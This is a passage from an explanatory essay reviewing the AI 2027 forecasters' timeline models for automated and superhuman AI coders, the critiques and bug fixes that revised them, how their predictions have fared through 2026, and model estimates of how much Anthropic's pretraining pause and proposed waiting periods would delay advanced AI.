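| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters agreed most on the first gap, which they could calculate from METR's trend. FutureSearch's estimate for it was the lowest of the three. Almost all of the disagreement came from gaps with little or no data. For the gaps after the first, FutureSearch's medians add up to 62 months and Jurkovic's to less than 17.

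Some of these numbers were rough, including Lifland's estimate for feedback. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score as it works, and he guessed that removing this help would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this covered 5 to 50 percent of the difference between the benchmark and vague real-world work, so he multiplied by 2 to 10 (although 5 percent implies a factor of 20). He then cut the result by half or more because an AI that could handle month-long projects would already have learned much of the skill. OpenAI's o3-mini combined the guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which he kept because it seemed about right.

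FutureSearch expected this gap to be harder to close because an AI at a real company would have to follow the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, its forecasters still call the method clever and say they much prefer forecasts from a model to those from "vibes". With their own inputs, the method gave a median of January 2032.

The model shortened the total to account for AI's help with research. The next table gives each forecaster's median year for a superhuman coder, with an 80 percent interval.

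| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | Not used |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall forecasts add each forecaster's judgment about things the models leave out, such as politics and the economy. All three are later than 2027, the scenario's date. While the group was writing the scenario, its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the start of very rapid progress from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The blog suggested reading the scenario as faster than about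 80 percent of the possibilities.

### titotal's critique

The best-known criticism of these models is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a blogger and computational physicist who went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind them. It argued that the models lacked a strong theoretical basis and did not match past data well. Much of the critique was about the accelerating curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, recounts also finding the curve suspicious and setting its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

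The formula from the simplified run shows what is strange about the curve. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. Large changes to the start or the target therefore make little difference:

| Start | Target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
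|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 256 hours | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 15 seconds | 256 hours | March 2031 | April 2028 |

If AI in March 2025 had been able to do only 15-second tasks, the result on the accelerating curve would have come just seven months later. The date depends much more on the size of the acceleration, for which there was hardly any evidence. The original model used 10 percent in every accelerating run. With 5 percent, AI reaches 256-hour tasks in March 2028, and with 15 percent it does so in March 2027.

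The curve also fits the past badly. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes in April 2025. If each doubling had taken longer than the next by the same rule, they would have taken 109 months in total, and AI would have had a two-second horizon in early 2016, three years before GPT-2.

How much this matters is disputed. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought many of the disagreements were about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. The forecasters could reasonably believe that acceleration begins only at longer horizons, which would make old data little help in predicting it. But if so, the data can't support the curve either, and the 45 percent is only Lifland's opinion.

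Lifland replied that nobody should lower the starting horizon without changing anything else, because acceleration is less likely when horizons are short. He also called the model the "least bad" one available and asked what titotal would use instead. He had published it partly so that other people could find its mistakes, which they did, and partly to justify the scenario's dates. That second purpose is a reason for caution, because the dates may have influenced the model.

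### What the forecasters changed

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, mostly because of suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The chance of acceleration now started at 25 percent and rose as horizons got longer, and the size of the acceleration varied between runs. These two changes moved the median of the time-horizon model by about six months. Correcting a separate error moved it by 13 months. The old version had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development because it had not properly accounted for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance takes more research than the last.

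Altogether, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps model. titotal acknowledged that the new version addressed some of the objections but thought most still stood.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed another error, a bug in their code that had made their median date about nine months too early. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at first and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the speed-up halfway there should be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The error is a good reason to publish code and to put little weight on the exact month in such a forecast.

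The group replaced both models that month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. It also introduced a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

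The next changes were all toward earlier dates:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's new task suite and the latest models both showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that he judged a time horizon of one year would be enough, down from three. This shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

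### From time horizons to uplift

In August the forecasters stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of titotal's case in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about acceleration, which could lead to vastly different predictions.

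Their preferred measure became coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028, counting from August 2026.

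The target is easier to define than a time horizon, but the starting value is much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives a date of autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

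The forecasters also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they might have unknowingly chosen inputs that favored their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

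The final forecasts for an automated coder still differed widely:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters used the same model with their own inputs and then adjusted the result. Lifland moved his date later in case the model had undiscovered flaws. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. The AI Futures Project says the biggest reason Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree, apart from their inputs to the model, is probably a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo looks at the progress of coding agents and feels that 2027 or 2028 is right, while Lifland feels that it will take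 longer.

### The November 2026 revision

The forecast dates moved again less than three months later. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data, and it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. By that guess, AI alone raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

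Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had put a low probability on this speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large one by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, because it requires that a company do better with the AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

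They reached these dates partly through simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or in 2028. They also kept only the model's simulated futures in which, by November 2026, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and the median date in these was February 2027. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is a standard technique, but it assumes that the right answer is among the remaining runs. Because the evidence was so unlikely under the model, the model may have the wrong structure, and the forecasters could not yet say what had gone wrong.

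The evidence is also uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1 times, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in Anthropic's experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier shown that AI could explain most of the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times as fast. That would imply that a company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its AI, which he finds implausible. OpenAI's researchers answered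 a similar question about what they would give up for the newest AI, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

These objections weaken the case for 2027 but do not refute it, and Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be above 1.3. His argument about the last step, from AI research to all white-collar work, is stronger. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not persuade someone who expects AI to struggle in other fields for lack of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

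### How the forecasts have fared

In Lifland's first time-horizon model, 2026 was the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. That year is nearly over, and no company is known to have one. The overall forecasts are harder to judge yet, because the earliest median among them is 2028.

Time horizons have grown faster than in either simplified run. For April 2026, 13 months after the start, the runs predicted a horizon of 1 hour 51 minutes with constant doublings and 2 hours 21 minutes with acceleration. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out that month, was 3 hours 6 minutes. This doesn't show that the accelerating curve was right, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's own long-term trend. But even the constant run gives about seven hours for the end of 2026, twice what LEAP's experts forecast a year later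 with newer data.

The RE-Bench curve is harder to check. It implied that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13.

The scenario's authors have also graded its many other predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

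Their least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen. AI Digest's respondents got a similar Gallup question wrong. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has. They were more accurate about the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which they predicted would be about six months and one later analysis put at seven.

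The grades for uplift matter most, because the models' dates depend on how much AI helps with research. Early in 2026 the forecasters estimated that uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then. In November they concluded from METR's report that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing suggests that they don't have a reliable measurement of uplift, which is what they most need to extrapolate, although the two measures aren't identical and AI did improve quickly over those months.

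It is also unclear whether their judgment improved on the models. In 2025 Lifland's gaps model gave December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more right and that he was glad he had adjusted. By November he expected an even more capable AI in 2027. FutureSearch is also revising its forecasts. In 2025 it gave the latest dates because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. It had found the scenario farfetched, but a year later it thought many of the scenario's specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

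### Estimating the effect of a delay

The forecasters now also use their model to compare policies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

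The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Amodei had also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and had suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives the model's median delays if companies kept to these rules throughout the period of rapid progress.

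| Policy | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and keeps the company from using its best AI to build the next one.

Comparisons like these may be more reliable than the dates because each uses two runs with the same inputs, so an error that shifts both by six months cancels out. An error in how much AI speeds up research does not cancel out, because the waiting periods work by limiting that speedup. The two-to-three-day figure also covers only the pause in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would add to the delay.

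If companies slow down much more than this, nobody will be able to score the group's forecasts for 2027 properly, because since August its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible.
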